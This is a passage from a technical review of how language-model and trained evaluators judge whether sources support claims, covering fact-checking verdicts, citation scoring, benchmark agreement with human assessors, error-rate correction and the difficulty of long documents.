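In the usual format, models wrote their reasoning and then a verdict. In a second format, they listed the evidence for and against the claim before giving a verdict. The table counts "supports" and "refutes" verdicts on the 150 claims. According to the dataset, all of these verdicts are errors.

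| Model | One-sided verdicts, usual format | One-sided verdicts after listing evidence | Of these, verdicts against evidence on the model's own list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 | 27 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 33 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 | 58 | 27 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 | 37 | 13 |

Listing the evidence reduced these errors for three of the four models. Some of the improvement came from models calling evidence "conflicting" when it all pointed one way. In about two thirds of the remaining errors by GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the model had listed opposing evidence, typically two items, and then ruled against it. Listing the evidence before the verdict allows it to change the verdict but doesn't ensure that it will.

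Some of these verdicts may be reasonable, because a model might list a weak objection and rightly give it little weight. AVeriTeC reports a kappa of 0.62 for agreement on verdicts overall but none for the "conflicting" label alone, and Xu did not complete a planned human review of these claims. But the prompt strongly encouraged the label, with three worked examples. When the prompt only named the four labels, each model gave one-sided verdicts on 59 to 64 per cent of the claims.

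Xu also tested whether the models could detect the conflict at all. In a new conversation, Xu gave each model the claim and evidence again and asked whether the evidence pointed both ways, with a quotation for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra detected the conflict in 29 of the 44 claims it had got wrong, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. They reported a conflict in only 8 and 12 per cent, respectively, of the claims with one-sided evidence that they had got right. The other two models did not meet conditions Xu had set in advance for trusting their replies. For GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, a separate question about contrary evidence would be a useful test of whether a quotation is fairly chosen.

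Another of Xu's measurements suggests that a model often settles on its verdict while reasoning, before it fills in the verdict field. When a model wrote its reasoning first, it gave its chosen verdict a probability of at least 0.99998 in all 279 responses. VERDI reports similarly extreme probabilities in JSON output. The probability of the word "yes" is therefore a poor measure of how strong the evidence is.

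These results don't isolate the effect of order, because both formats put some reasoning before the verdict, and the second also changed the task. Wan and colleagues' output formats scored about the same, but they don't isolate it either, because only the JSON format asked for a description of the evidence before the verdict. A cleaner experiment would use the same instructions and fields and change only the order of the fields.

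### When the evidence and the verdict disagree

A program can compare the verdict with the evidence and withhold the verdict if the two don't match. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, studied a system with such rules, using a 9-billion-parameter model on 293 claims. The model labels each passage as supporting or refuting the claim and gives its confidence in the label. A "supported" verdict stands only if the model has labelled at least one passage as supporting, with a confidence of at least 0.6, and has reported that the evidence covers what the claim asserts. If a verdict fails the rules, the program can change it to "not enough information".

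One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system retrieved a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The model labelled the sentence as refuting the claim, and its written justification reached the same conclusion, but its verdict was "supported". The program found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. Pavlíček and colleagues list the verdict first and the justification last when they describe the model's reply. If the model wrote them in that order, it may have reached the right answer only after giving the wrong one.

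The system was first tested on small collections in which the evidence was easy to find, to separate errors of judgement from failures to find evidence. It returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that it should have marked as supported or refuted. The model had received all the evidence it needed for 33 of them. It reached no verdict on 15 of those 33, and the rules overturned its definite verdict on the other 18.

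On the AVeriTeC claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65.0 per cent, so they must have changed more correct verdicts to wrong ones than they fixed. Accuracy doesn't capture their full effect, because it counts a false "supported" and a mistaken "not enough information" as equally bad. In the Labor Day case the score stayed the same, but a reader would be better off with the second error than the first.

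The same research group used evidence differently in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*. In its Tribunal procedure, two models propose quotations for or against the claim, and a program checks that the quotations are genuine. Another model then judges what each quotation establishes, without being told which side the quotation was meant to help. The Tribunal reaches a verdict only if at least one quotation survives.

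On 300 AVeriTeC claims, the Tribunal alone was right on 153 to 164, because it left almost half of them undecided. A single 9-billion-parameter model was right on 186. Using the Tribunal's verdict where it reached one and the single model's verdict everywhere else raised the total to 195. When the evidence falls short, keeping the single model's verdict seems to work better than changing it to "not enough information".

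However, the benefit may not come from the quotations, because asking the same model five times and taking a majority vote gave 196 correct verdicts at a similar cost. Between 77 and 81 per cent of the Tribunal's verdicts were correct, and using them overturned 4 or 5 per cent of the verdicts the single model had got right.

### Verdicts from memory

A rater can correctly judge an answer to be true without finding it in the source. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered most questions about *Les Misérables* without the book, so it could probably also have judged many answers from memory and then looked for passages to match its verdicts. Those passages might pass the first two tests even though they had no influence on the verdicts.

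One way to detect this is to withhold the relevant evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, the models normally received AVeriTeC's evidence for a claim mixed with passages written for other claims. In a second condition, they received only the other passages. A model that relied on what it was given should then nearly always have declined to decide, but the single models and the Tribunal still decided between 7 and 14 per cent of the claims.

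The researchers don't count all of these verdicts as errors, because earlier work found that models often answer correctly from memory when the text they receive is insufficient. That is reasonable for fact-checking, which tests whether a claim is true. But in an attribution check, a "yes" based on memory is wrong even if the answer is true, because the source doesn't support the answer.

The Tribunal's result is more surprising because the Tribunal cannot decide without a genuine quotation. Its models must have accepted some quotation from passages that people had written about other claims. A few of those passages may have been relevant by chance. In other cases, a model that already judged the claim true may have treated a loosely related sentence as stronger evidence than it was, an error that string matching would not catch.

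Researchers could test a rater of novels in the same way, by giving it the question and answer with a different book and counting how often it still returned "yes". This would measure how often the rater accepts unsupported answers, but not whether memory affected a particular verdict when the right book was in the prompt.

### The same fact in several places

Deleting a passage and running the rater again can also mislead, because the same fact may appear more than once in a source. Yuan, Yao and colleagues studied this in long documents with charts and tables (*One Fact, Many Places*, 2026). One question is about the highest percentage of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer, 92, is in a chart on page 7, which the dataset lists as the evidence. It is also in the text of page 7, and in a chart and a sentence on page 34. If an experimenter hides the first chart,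 a model can still find the answer elsewhere, so the chart appears to have had no influence.

Yuan and colleagues compared hiding only the listed evidence with hiding every copy of it they had found. GPT-6.1 Sol had correctly answered 32 questions whose facts appeared more than once in the pages it received. It still answered 30 correctly when they hid the listed evidence, but only 17 when they hid all the copies. Three other models showed a similar drop.

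The 17 remaining correct answers don't show that the model ignored the document. It might have used a copy that the researchers missed, inferred the answer from related facts or known it already. On a separate set of questions whose key fact appeared in only one place, GPT-6.1 Sol still gave the correct answer a third of the time after the researchers hid that fact.

Hiding one passage tests whether the model needed that passage, and hiding every copy tests whether it needed the fact. Neither test can identify which copy the model used. If pages 7 and 34 both give the same figure, a model that cites page 34 may have taken it from page 7. This matters little to someone verifying the answer, because either page is enough to check it.

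Copies also cause problems for researchers who score extracted evidence against a list of correct passages. If the list includes only the chart on page 7, a model that cites the copy on page 34 gets no credit, although its evidence is just as good. Yuan and colleagues found a copy outside the listed evidence for about 20 per cent of the questions they tested from one dataset. In another dataset, where models choose from 15 candidate passages, 28 per cent of questions had an unlisted passage that was enough to establish a required fact. An AI model identified these passages. Two human reviewers who checked 60 questions found that it had missed some copies, so the true rates are probably higher.

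Giving credit for copies changed the rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th among 91 systems, and a version of Qwen2.5 trained for the task rose from 20th to 4th. The trained model cited fewer than two passages per question on average, while Claude cited about five and so had more chances to include the listed one. Among the 65 strongest systems, the new scoring reversed the order of 11 per cent of pairs.

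Novels probably have the same problem, since later chapters often refer back to important events. A fairer method is to list the facts needed for the answer and, for each fact, accept any passage that establishes it. For the George Harrison answer, the method would require one passage giving his date of birth and one giving the album's release date, wherever they appear in the source.

### Evidence for a "no"

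A rater can justify a "no" as easily as a "yes" when the source contradicts the answer, by quoting the sentence that conflicts with it. A quotation helps less when the source supports only part of the answer. For example, a passage that dates the opening of the New York subway to 1904 doesn't support "late 1904", but another passage in the source might give the month.

If the source never mentions the subject, a model that has to give evidence can only return an empty list or a passage that doesn't settle the question. The evidence for a "no" verdict is the whole source. One overlooked sentence could prove the verdict wrong, but a person would have to read everything to confirm it, which is impractical for a novel as long as *Les Misérables*.

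The Tribunal avoids the problem by never issuing a verdict of "not enough information". If no quotation passes its checks, it gives no verdict, and the researchers score this as "not enough information". An absence of evidence and a failure to recognise evidence are therefore scored the same way. Failures to recognise evidence were common in Pavlíček and colleagues' system. The model had been given complete evidence for 33 of the 34 claims that the system wrongly labelled "not enough information".

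A rater can make a "no" easier to check by naming the unsupported part of the answer and quoting the closest passage it found. In the aspirin example, it could quote the recommendation and report that it found no support for "from 12 weeks". A person or a second model would then know what to search for. The further search in *Verifiable by Construction* worked this way and found support for nearly half of all Claude Opus 5's claims after the original quotations had proved insufficient.

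The test for fair choice has the same difficulty because it also requires showing that something is absent. A lawyer can read all of section 4 of the Canadian Act and confirm that no other exception there applies to the embassy. With a whole novel, however, a rater can report only that it searched for contrary passages and found none.

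## How closely AutoAIS verdicts match human ratings

AutoAIS scores match human ratings much more closely when averaged over a system's answers than on any single answer. A developer choosing between two systems mainly needs accurate averages, but they are weak evidence that the "yes" a reader sees next to a particular answer is right.

### Average scores and single verdicts

In this invented example, human raters and an automatic check judge ten answers from each of three systems.

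| System | Answers the raters accept | Answers the check accepts | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The check gives all three systems exactly the right score, so it ranks them correctly. But only 18 of its 30 verdicts are right, and random guessing would get about 15.

A check can track systems well even if its errors don't cancel. The one used earlier to illustrate balanced accuracy accepts 90 per cent of attributable answers and 40 per cent of unattributable ones, whichever system wrote them. If a share *p* of a system's answers is attributable, the share that the check accepts is

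0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.5*p*

Systems with true scores of 80, 50 and 20 per cent therefore get 80, 65 and 50. Researchers often compare two sets of scores using Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. Here it is exactly 1, although the check overrates the worst system by 30 points. The correlation is also 1 for any other check that accepts attributable answers more often than unattributable ones, as long as both rates are the same for every system. A high correlation shows that the rates are fairly stable, or that the systems differ so much that instability hardly matters, but it doesn't show that the rates are good.

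In 2022, Bohnet and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between AutoAIS scores and human scores across their question-answering systems. When they compared ratings question by question, for one system at a time, the correlation was "much lower and more variable". They advise against reading individual AutoAIS scores too closely.

Exact match, an older way of scoring short answers, had a correlation of only 0.45 with the human scores across systems. It tests whether an answer has the same words as a reference answer, so it can mark correct answers wrong when they are worded differently or are more up to date than the reference. It also doesn't check the cited passage. Two of the systems gave the same answers, so both scored 53.3 per cent on exact match, but one cited the top search result and the other cited the top result that contained the answer. Human raters gave the first 51.0 per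 cent and the second 63.3, and AutoAIS came close with 50.1 and 64.1.

The 0.96 correlation is partly due to the wide range of the systems' human scores, from 26 to 65.5 per cent. AutoAIS was less reliable at comparing systems with similar human scores. Two systems had a language model answer the question first and then searched for a supporting passage. AutoAIS scored them almost 7 points apart, at 48.5 and 41.9 per cent, while human raters gave them 49.4 and 48.6 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error.

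The gap between AutoAIS and human scores also depended on how a system retrieved its passages. AutoAIS scored all seven systems that used keyword search 2 to 7 points lower than human raters did. For the ten that used a neural retriever, which matches texts by meaning, it was within about 3 points of the human score. A developer who switched from keyword search to a neural retriever would therefore tend to see a bigger improvement in AutoAIS scores than in human ratings.

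### Early checks of single verdicts

Gao, Yen and colleagues compared ALCE's citation scores with human judgements in 2023. The verdicts behind citation recall, which measures whether the cited passages together support a statement, matched the human judgements 85.1 per cent of the time. Those behind citation precision, which measures whether each citation is needed, matched 77.6 per cent of the time. The classifier cannot recognise partial support, which explains part of the gap.

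In ExpertQA, a harder test, specialists wrote questions about their own fields and judged the claims in the answers. AutoAIS had high precision and low recall against their ratings. The experts usually agreed when it accepted a claim, but it rejected many claims that they had accepted.

High precision is easy to reach on ExpertQA because most of its claims are attributable. In the version that Hobbs and Hinson (2026) used in *GauntletScore*, people had marked 2,971 of the 3,702 claims as supported. A check that accepted claims at random would therefore have a precision of about 80 per cent. Low recall is more informative, and later evaluators also had it. The five that Godbole and Jia studied rejected between 31.5 and 65.1 per cent of the attributable claims in ExpertQA.

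AttributionBench (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined several datasets of this kind into one benchmark. According to Godbole and Jia, its error analysis found that evaluators have trouble with nuanced claims, and that many errors arise because human annotators had information the evaluator lacked. For example, an annotator might read a whole web page when the evaluator receives only an excerpt. If the excerpt omits the supporting sentence, the evaluator is right to answer "no", but the benchmark counts this as an error.

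### Language models and trained assessors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides human assessors for the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations. In 2024, TREC added a track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which research teams submit systems that answer questions with citations.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with NIST's assessors on answers from 45 submitted systems. Both judged whether the first passage cited for a sentence supported it fully, partially or not at all. GPT-4o's prompt included the "according to" test from the AIS standard.

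On 22 topics, the assessors judged 6,742 sentences without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and their labels matched GPT-4o's for 56 per cent of them. If both had assigned labels at random, each in the same proportions, about 34 per cent would have matched. GPT-4o chose "no support" less often than the assessors did, for 18 per cent of the sentences compared with 35 per cent.

Much of the disagreement was about partial support. If only full support counts as "yes", as in the AIS standard, agreement rises to about 74 per cent. GPT-4o accepted about 74 per cent of the sentences that the assessors found fully supported, and rejected about 73 per cent of the others.

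Agreement was again much better for whole systems. Kendall's tau between the two sets of average scores was above 0.79, so GPT-4o and the assessors put roughly nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order.

On another 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72 per cent. Showing the label first could save work, but the higher agreement is poor evidence of accuracy, because people tend to keep a plausible label they have already been shown.

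Thakur and colleagues then asked another person to judge 537 of the sentences on which GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed. Among those from the 22 topics, this person's label matched GPT-4o's 51 per cent of the time and the assessor's 31 per cent. This shows that when GPT-4o disagrees with a human label, the model is often not the one in error. It doesn't show that GPT-4o is the better judge overall, because the sample excludes any mistakes that GPT-4o and the assessors both made, and only one person judged the disputed sentences.

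The assessors' mistakes mostly came from careless reading. One answer said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gives both ages, but the assessor chose "no support". In other cases, assessors seem to have accepted a sentence because they already knew it was true. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence, treated related terms such as "police" and "security specialists" as equivalent, or gave partial credit to a passage that was only on the same topic.

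A second language model is a poor way to settle such disputes. Llama 3.1 405B also judged the 537 sentences, and it agreed with GPT-4o far more often than the human tie-breaker did (a kappa of 0.60 against 0.29 on the 22 topics). The two models probably share biases, such as a tendency to choose "partial support", so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

The following year's track had longer questions and used GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model, as the automatic judge. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern. The model ranked whole systems much as the assessors did, but its scores for a system's answers to individual questions matched theirs less closely.

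### The best evaluators in 2026

Developers of automatic checks now compare them mainly on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven datasets in which people have judged whether a document supports a claim. Its test set has 29,320 claims. The public leaderboard ranks checks by balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets.

In mid-November 2026, the five best published averages were between 78.5 and 79.5 per cent, all from "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of generating text. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, report 79.51 per cent for it. GauntletScore breaks each claim into parts, asks models from different companies about each part and combines their answers by a fixed rule. The score's 95 per cent confidence interval, 78.5 to 80.5, includes the two best published averages, so the order at the top of the leaderboard means little.

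These averages are only about 2 points above the 77.4 per cent that Godbole and Jia report for Bespoke-7B, one of the leading systems at the time of their study. Scores also vary widely between datasets. The top decision model scores 90.5 per cent on RAGTruth, which contains answers and summaries written by language models, and 60.4 per cent on ExpertQA. All the leading systems score close to 60 per cent on ExpertQA, only 10 points better than guessing.

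Hobbs and Hinson also ran GauntletScore's three models separately on a sample of 2,992 claims. They don't name the models, but A and B are decision models and C is a general-purpose language model.

| Evaluator | Attributable claims accepted | Unattributable claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
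| Model C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

The balanced accuracies are within about 2 points of each other, but model B accepts a third of the unattributable claims and model C only a fifth. GauntletScore rejects fewer claims than model C because it counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree. Hobbs and Hinson defend this rule by arguing that false alarms waste experts' time and teach people to ignore the check. That is a fair argument for a tool that experts use every day, but it is less convincing if a missed error could harm someone.

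### Five evaluators with similar scores

*Verify with Caution* examined how such differences affect researchers' conclusions. Godbole and Jia ran five evaluators on the validation set of LLM-AggreFact: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Bespoke-7B and two smaller MiniCheck models, one based on RoBERTa and one on Flan-T5. They split RAGTruth into its four parts, bringing the total to 14 datasets. GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-7B had almost the same average balanced accuracy, and the other three scored a few points lower, close to one another.

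The evaluators often flagged different claims as unattributable. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap by dividing the number of claims that both evaluators flagged by the number that at least one flagged. If each flags 30 claims and 20 are the same, the overlap is 20 out of 40, or 50 per cent. For GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-7B, the overlap was below 50 per cent on five of the 14 datasets and below 65 per cent on nine. A developer who reads the flagged claims to learn what a system gets wrong could therefore reach different conclusions with each evaluator.

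They also gave very different estimates of how often a system makes unsupported claims. The table shows one system's results on TofuEval-MediaSum, a dataset of dialogue summaries.

| Rater | Balanced accuracy on this dataset | Claims flagged | Summaries with a flagged claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | – | 19.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.5% | 6.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.3% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
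| Bespoke-7B | 72.1% | 15.7% | 40.4% |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 68.4% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 68.8% | 31.4% | 78.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo and the RoBERTa model have nearly the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo's estimate of the error rate is a third of the true rate, while the RoBERTa model's is more than one and a half times the true rate. For individual claims, GPT-4 Turbo's estimate is 13 percentage points too low and the RoBERTa model's is 12 points too high. Both gaps grow to 30 points for whole summaries, because a single flagged claim makes a summary unattributable.

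An evaluator may err in different directions on different datasets. On RAGTruth's answers to search questions, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 21.0 per cent of the claims by Llama 2 70B, although annotators had found only 3.6 per cent unattributable. On the dialogue summaries, GPT-4 Turbo erred the other way. Researchers who used it there to measure how far the best current system is from perfect would wrongly conclude that their new benchmark was nearly solved.

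Misestimates can also favour some systems over others. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo overstated the lowest error rate among small models by 7.3 points, but the lowest among large models by only 0.8. Someone using it to decide whether a cheap small model is good enough would judge that model too harshly.

### When the evaluators misorder systems

Godbole and Jia took pairs of systems and tested whether their error rates differed significantly, first using the human labels and then each evaluator's verdicts. They counted a pair as wrongly ordered if the two tests disagreed. GPT-4 Turbo got an average of 26 per cent of pairs wrong over eight datasets, and Bespoke-7B got 20 per cent wrong.

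In nearly all of these errors, the evaluator either found a difference between systems that the human labels did not show or missed one that they did. Evaluators almost never ranked the significantly worse system above the better one. The paper's detailed results include one such reversal, by the RoBERTa model.

The evaluators did best when the systems' error rates differed widely. In LFQA, a dataset of long answers, the human-labelled error rates of the six systems ranged from 7 to 79 per cent. Bespoke-7B compared all 15 pairs of systems correctly, and GPT-4 Turbo compared 14 correctly. On the dialogue summaries, all six systems had error rates close to 20 per cent and no pair differed significantly, but GPT-4 Turbo still found five significant differences.

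Rank correlations show a similar problem. On six datasets with six systems each, Kendall's tau averaged 0.84 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.67 for Bespoke-7B. On two of the datasets, Bespoke-7B's tau was 0.47, which means it ranked 4 of the 15 pairs of systems in the opposite order from the human labels. Some of these pairs have nearly equal error rates, so their reversals may be due to chance. Godbole and Jia consider the correlations unreliable with so few systems and recommend that future benchmarks include more systems and more examples from each.

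### Bias toward copied wording

Evaluators tend to accept claims that reuse the source's words and reject claims that paraphrase it. Godbole and Jia measured copying with ROUGE-2 precision, the share of a claim's two-word sequences that also appear in the source.

Suppose a source contains the sentence "Turkey says the jet ignored warnings to leave Turkish airspace". The claim "Russia says the jet ignored warnings to leave Turkish airspace" shares eight of its nine two-word sequences with the source, an overlap of 89 per cent, but it is not attributable because it names the wrong country. The claim "According to Turkey, the aircraft disregarded instructions to get out of its skies" is attributable, although it shares no two-word sequences with the source.

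All five evaluators accepted fewer attributable claims when overlap with the source was low, and rejected fewer unattributable claims when it was high. For summaries and long answers, they rejected only about half of the unattributable claims that copied the most from the source.

The trend could mean that the evaluators rely on word overlap, but it could also arise because these claims are harder to judge. An unattributable claim that copies most of a sentence usually has one small error, which would be hard to spot by any method. An attributable claim that shares no words with the source may require more inference. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by rewriting claims without changing their meaning and checking whether the verdicts change. Godbole and Jia cite similar work by Sanjana Ramprasad and Byron Wallace (2024), which found that such edits can raise an evaluator's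 scores. This finding is better evidence than the trend that wording itself matters.

The pattern still affects recent models. One of the LLM-AggreFact datasets pairs full news articles with summaries that are mostly right. In the test set, Hobbs and Hinson found that model A accepted 97 per cent of the attributable summaries but caught only 21 of the 57 unattributable ones, while GauntletScore caught 33. Most of the errors that only GauntletScore caught were single wrong details, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped, and it often found them by checking the summary one sentence at a time.

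Stricter checking can reject supported claims when they are heavily paraphrased. On a set of one-sentence news summaries, GauntletScore accepted only 65 per cent of the attributable claims, and model A accepted 77 per cent. A system that paraphrases its source may therefore score lower than one that copies it, even if both are accurate.

### Correcting an error rate

Researchers can use a sample of claims labelled by people to correct an evaluator's estimate of the error rate. They need two figures from the sample. The *detection rate*, *d*, is the share of unattributable claims that the evaluator flags (its true negative rate). The *false alarm rate*, *a*, is the share of attributable claims that it flags (100 per cent minus its true positive rate).

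Let *p* be the true share of unattributable claims. The share that the evaluator flags, *f*, includes the errors it catches and its false alarms:

*f* = *dp* + *a*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*)

Suppose an evaluator flags 24 per cent of a system's claims, and that it detects 80 per cent of unattributable claims and wrongly flags 10 per cent of attributable ones. The corrected error rate is (24 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 14/70, or 20 per cent. Out of 1,000 claims, 200 would then be unattributable. The evaluator would flag 160 of those and 80 of the other 800, a total of 240, which matches the original 24 per cent.

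Godbole and Jia call the true positive rate *d* and the false positive rate *a*. Their formula works only if a "positive" is a flagged claim, but elsewhere in their paper a "positive" is an accepted claim. Applying the formula to published rates therefore requires knowing which meaning those rates use.

The correction assumes that the detection and false alarm rates in the sample also hold for the system being scored, and it is very sensitive to errors in those rates. Suppose the sample comes from a good system and contains only three unattributable claims. If the evaluator catches only one of them, the detection rate looks like 33 per cent instead of 80. The corrected error rate is then (24 − 10) / (33.3 − 10), or 60 per cent, which is three times the true figure.

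This happened when Godbole and Jia tested the formula using Bespoke-7B on answers by six systems in each part of RAGTruth. They measured the rates on one system, used them to correct the estimates for the other five, and repeated this for each system in turn. They also tried changing the evaluator's threshold, the probability above which it accepts a claim. One method set the threshold so that the flagged share equalled the human-labelled error rate in the sample, and another set it to get the best balanced accuracy. The table gives the average absolute error of the estimates in percentage points.

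| Part of RAGTruth | No correction | Formula | Threshold matched to the error rate | Threshold for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Texts written from Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

On average, the formula improved the estimates only for answers to search questions, and its results depended heavily on which system supplied the sample. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 made few unsupported claims, and using samples from either made the estimates worse in seven of eight cases. In the worst case, the average error rose from 4.5 points to 65.6 with a GPT-3.5 Turbo sample in which 0.8 per cent of the claims were unattributable.

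The other four systems, three versions of Llama 2 and one of Mistral, made more errors, and samples from them improved the estimates in 11 of 16 cases. Four of the five failures were on recent news, where the uncorrected estimates were already within about 3 points. Godbole and Jia advise against drawing the sample from the system with the lowest error rate. It would be safer to label claims from the system being scored, and to include enough flagged claims to measure the detection rate.

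Matching the threshold to the error rate was much more dependable, and improved the estimates in 23 of the 24 cases. It works by making an evaluator's false alarms and missed errors cancel out in the total, as in the invented example of three systems, so it doesn't necessarily make single verdicts more accurate. It also needs a probability that varies usefully from claim to claim. A prompted rater that returns only "yes" or "no" has no threshold to adjust, and if a rater is almost certain of every verdict, moving the threshold changes few of them.

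Choosing the threshold to maximise balanced accuracy made the estimates worse in all four parts of RAGTruth. Balanced accuracy gives the same weight to attributable and unattributable claims, even when few claims are unattributable, so the threshold that maximises it can give a poor estimate of the unattributable share. Suppose 5 per cent of claims are unattributable, and a new threshold raises the detection rate from 60 to 80 per cent and the false alarm rate from 5 to 15 per cent. Balanced accuracy improves from 77.5 to 82.5 per cent, but the flagged share rises from about 8 to 18 per cent, much further from the true 5 per cent.

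### Disputed human labels

All the agreement and accuracy figures here treat the human labels as correct, but some of those labels are wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for mistakes in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact. They had already removed statements that a language model classified as unverifiable, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where it is unclear what "this" refers to.

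Four language models judged each remaining example. If at least one disagreed with the human label and gave reasons that three further model judges rated as sound, two of the paper's authors reviewed the example. They reviewed 344 examples and concluded that 117 were mislabelled, 159 were ambiguous and the models were wrong on the other 68. Mislabelled examples made up 6.7 per cent of the whole set and ambiguous ones 9.1 per cent.

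Many of the ambiguous cases depend on how much a reader may infer or is expected to know. In one, like the summary about Jack Nicklaus's green jackets, an article mentions "United" and the claim refers to the "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United. Others involve rounding or a phrase with more than one meaning. The two reviewers at first agreed on only 52 per cent of the examples they examined.

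Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases changed the ranking of evaluators. The table shows three of the nine evaluators that Seo and colleagues ranked by macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for attributable and unattributable claims.

| Evaluator | Score with original labels | Rank | Score with corrected labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
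| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| OpenAI o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |

Some of the improvement comes from how the researchers found the errors. They examined a label only if a language model disagreed with it, so every correction moved a label toward some model's verdict. Wrong labels that all four models agreed with stayed in the data. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking to avoid favouring them, but o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may well make similar judgements. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, may have benefited less for that reason. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, though the errors that reviewers confirmed are real.

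Both this study and the TREC comparison suggest that human raters often miss support in the source. In the sample from one set of news summaries, the corrections raised the number of attributable examples from 47 to 62 and cut unattributable ones from 47 to 21, with the rest set aside as ambiguous. NIST's assessors likewise overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. An evaluator that accepts more claims than the raters did may be too lenient, or it may have detected support they missed.

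The same doubt applies to a corrected error rate. If the people who label the sample overlook supporting sentences, some of the evaluator's correct acceptances count as missed errors, and the measured detection rate is too low. In the worked example, a measured detection rate of 70 per cent instead of 80 would raise the corrected error rate from 20 per cent to 23. A second reviewer could catch some of these mistakes by checking the sample, especially claims where the evaluator and the first rater disagree.

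## Why long documents strain entailment checks

Most of these comparisons use sources that a person can read in a few minutes. The checks become less reliable with long reports and novels, only partly because of their length.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Trained classifiers learn mostly from short premises. Several of the datasets behind the TRUE classifier pair one sentence with another, so a whole chapter is unlike anything in its training data. Even without a long document, merging the passages cited for several claims can make the premise too long for the classifier. Partly for this reason, *ALiiCE* (2024), a method for scoring citations that appear mid-sentence, checks each claim in the sentence separately.

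Many models also have a fixed input limit, and a program may cut off whatever doesn't fit. In *ClueWeaver*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested local models on only the beginning of each text, up to the limit. A model can't confirm anything that appears only after the cut.

Even if the whole text fits in the model's input, the evidence may be spread over distant passages. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues collected claims about novels from people who had read them for *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024). One true claim about Kristen Perrin's *How to Solve Your Own Murder* is that Emily Sparrow, who disappeared in 1966, was pregnant with John's child. The chapters set in 1966 leave open which of two men was the father. Emily's baby grew up and had a daughter, Annie, and late in the book John tells Annie that he is her grandfather. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected the claim because the text never explicitly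 names the father.

A passage can also describe the right event and still be unclear without earlier chapters. "He" may refer to a man last named ten pages before. In an example from Karpinska and colleagues' NoCha dataset, a character in the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup* can't work out what kind of portal a "reagents key" opens because the object is actually the cure for a poison, which a reader of that scene alone wouldn't know.

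Finally, some claims are about a whole work, and no single passage states them. One NoCha claim is that none of the writers on a train went on an excursion, because they all had to stay for a festival event. To check it, a reader has to identify every writer and find out where each one went. The claim is false because Juliet, a passenger who is also an accomplished writer, went on the excursion. Claude 3 Opus accepted the claim, citing a passage about chairs set out for festival attendees.

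Annotators judged how much of the book a reader needs to check each of 121 claim pairs in NoCha. One or two sentences were enough for 12 per cent of the pairs, and a single longer passage for 40 per cent. The other 48 per cent required reasoning over the whole book. Ordinary answers may require less of the source, since these annotators were writing claims for a difficult test.

### Length and spread

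Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, separated the effect of length from that of spread, using 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Let *L* be the length of the text, *S* the total length of the evidence, and *H* the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last. Their measure of spread is

dispersion = (*H* − *S*) / (*L* − *S*)

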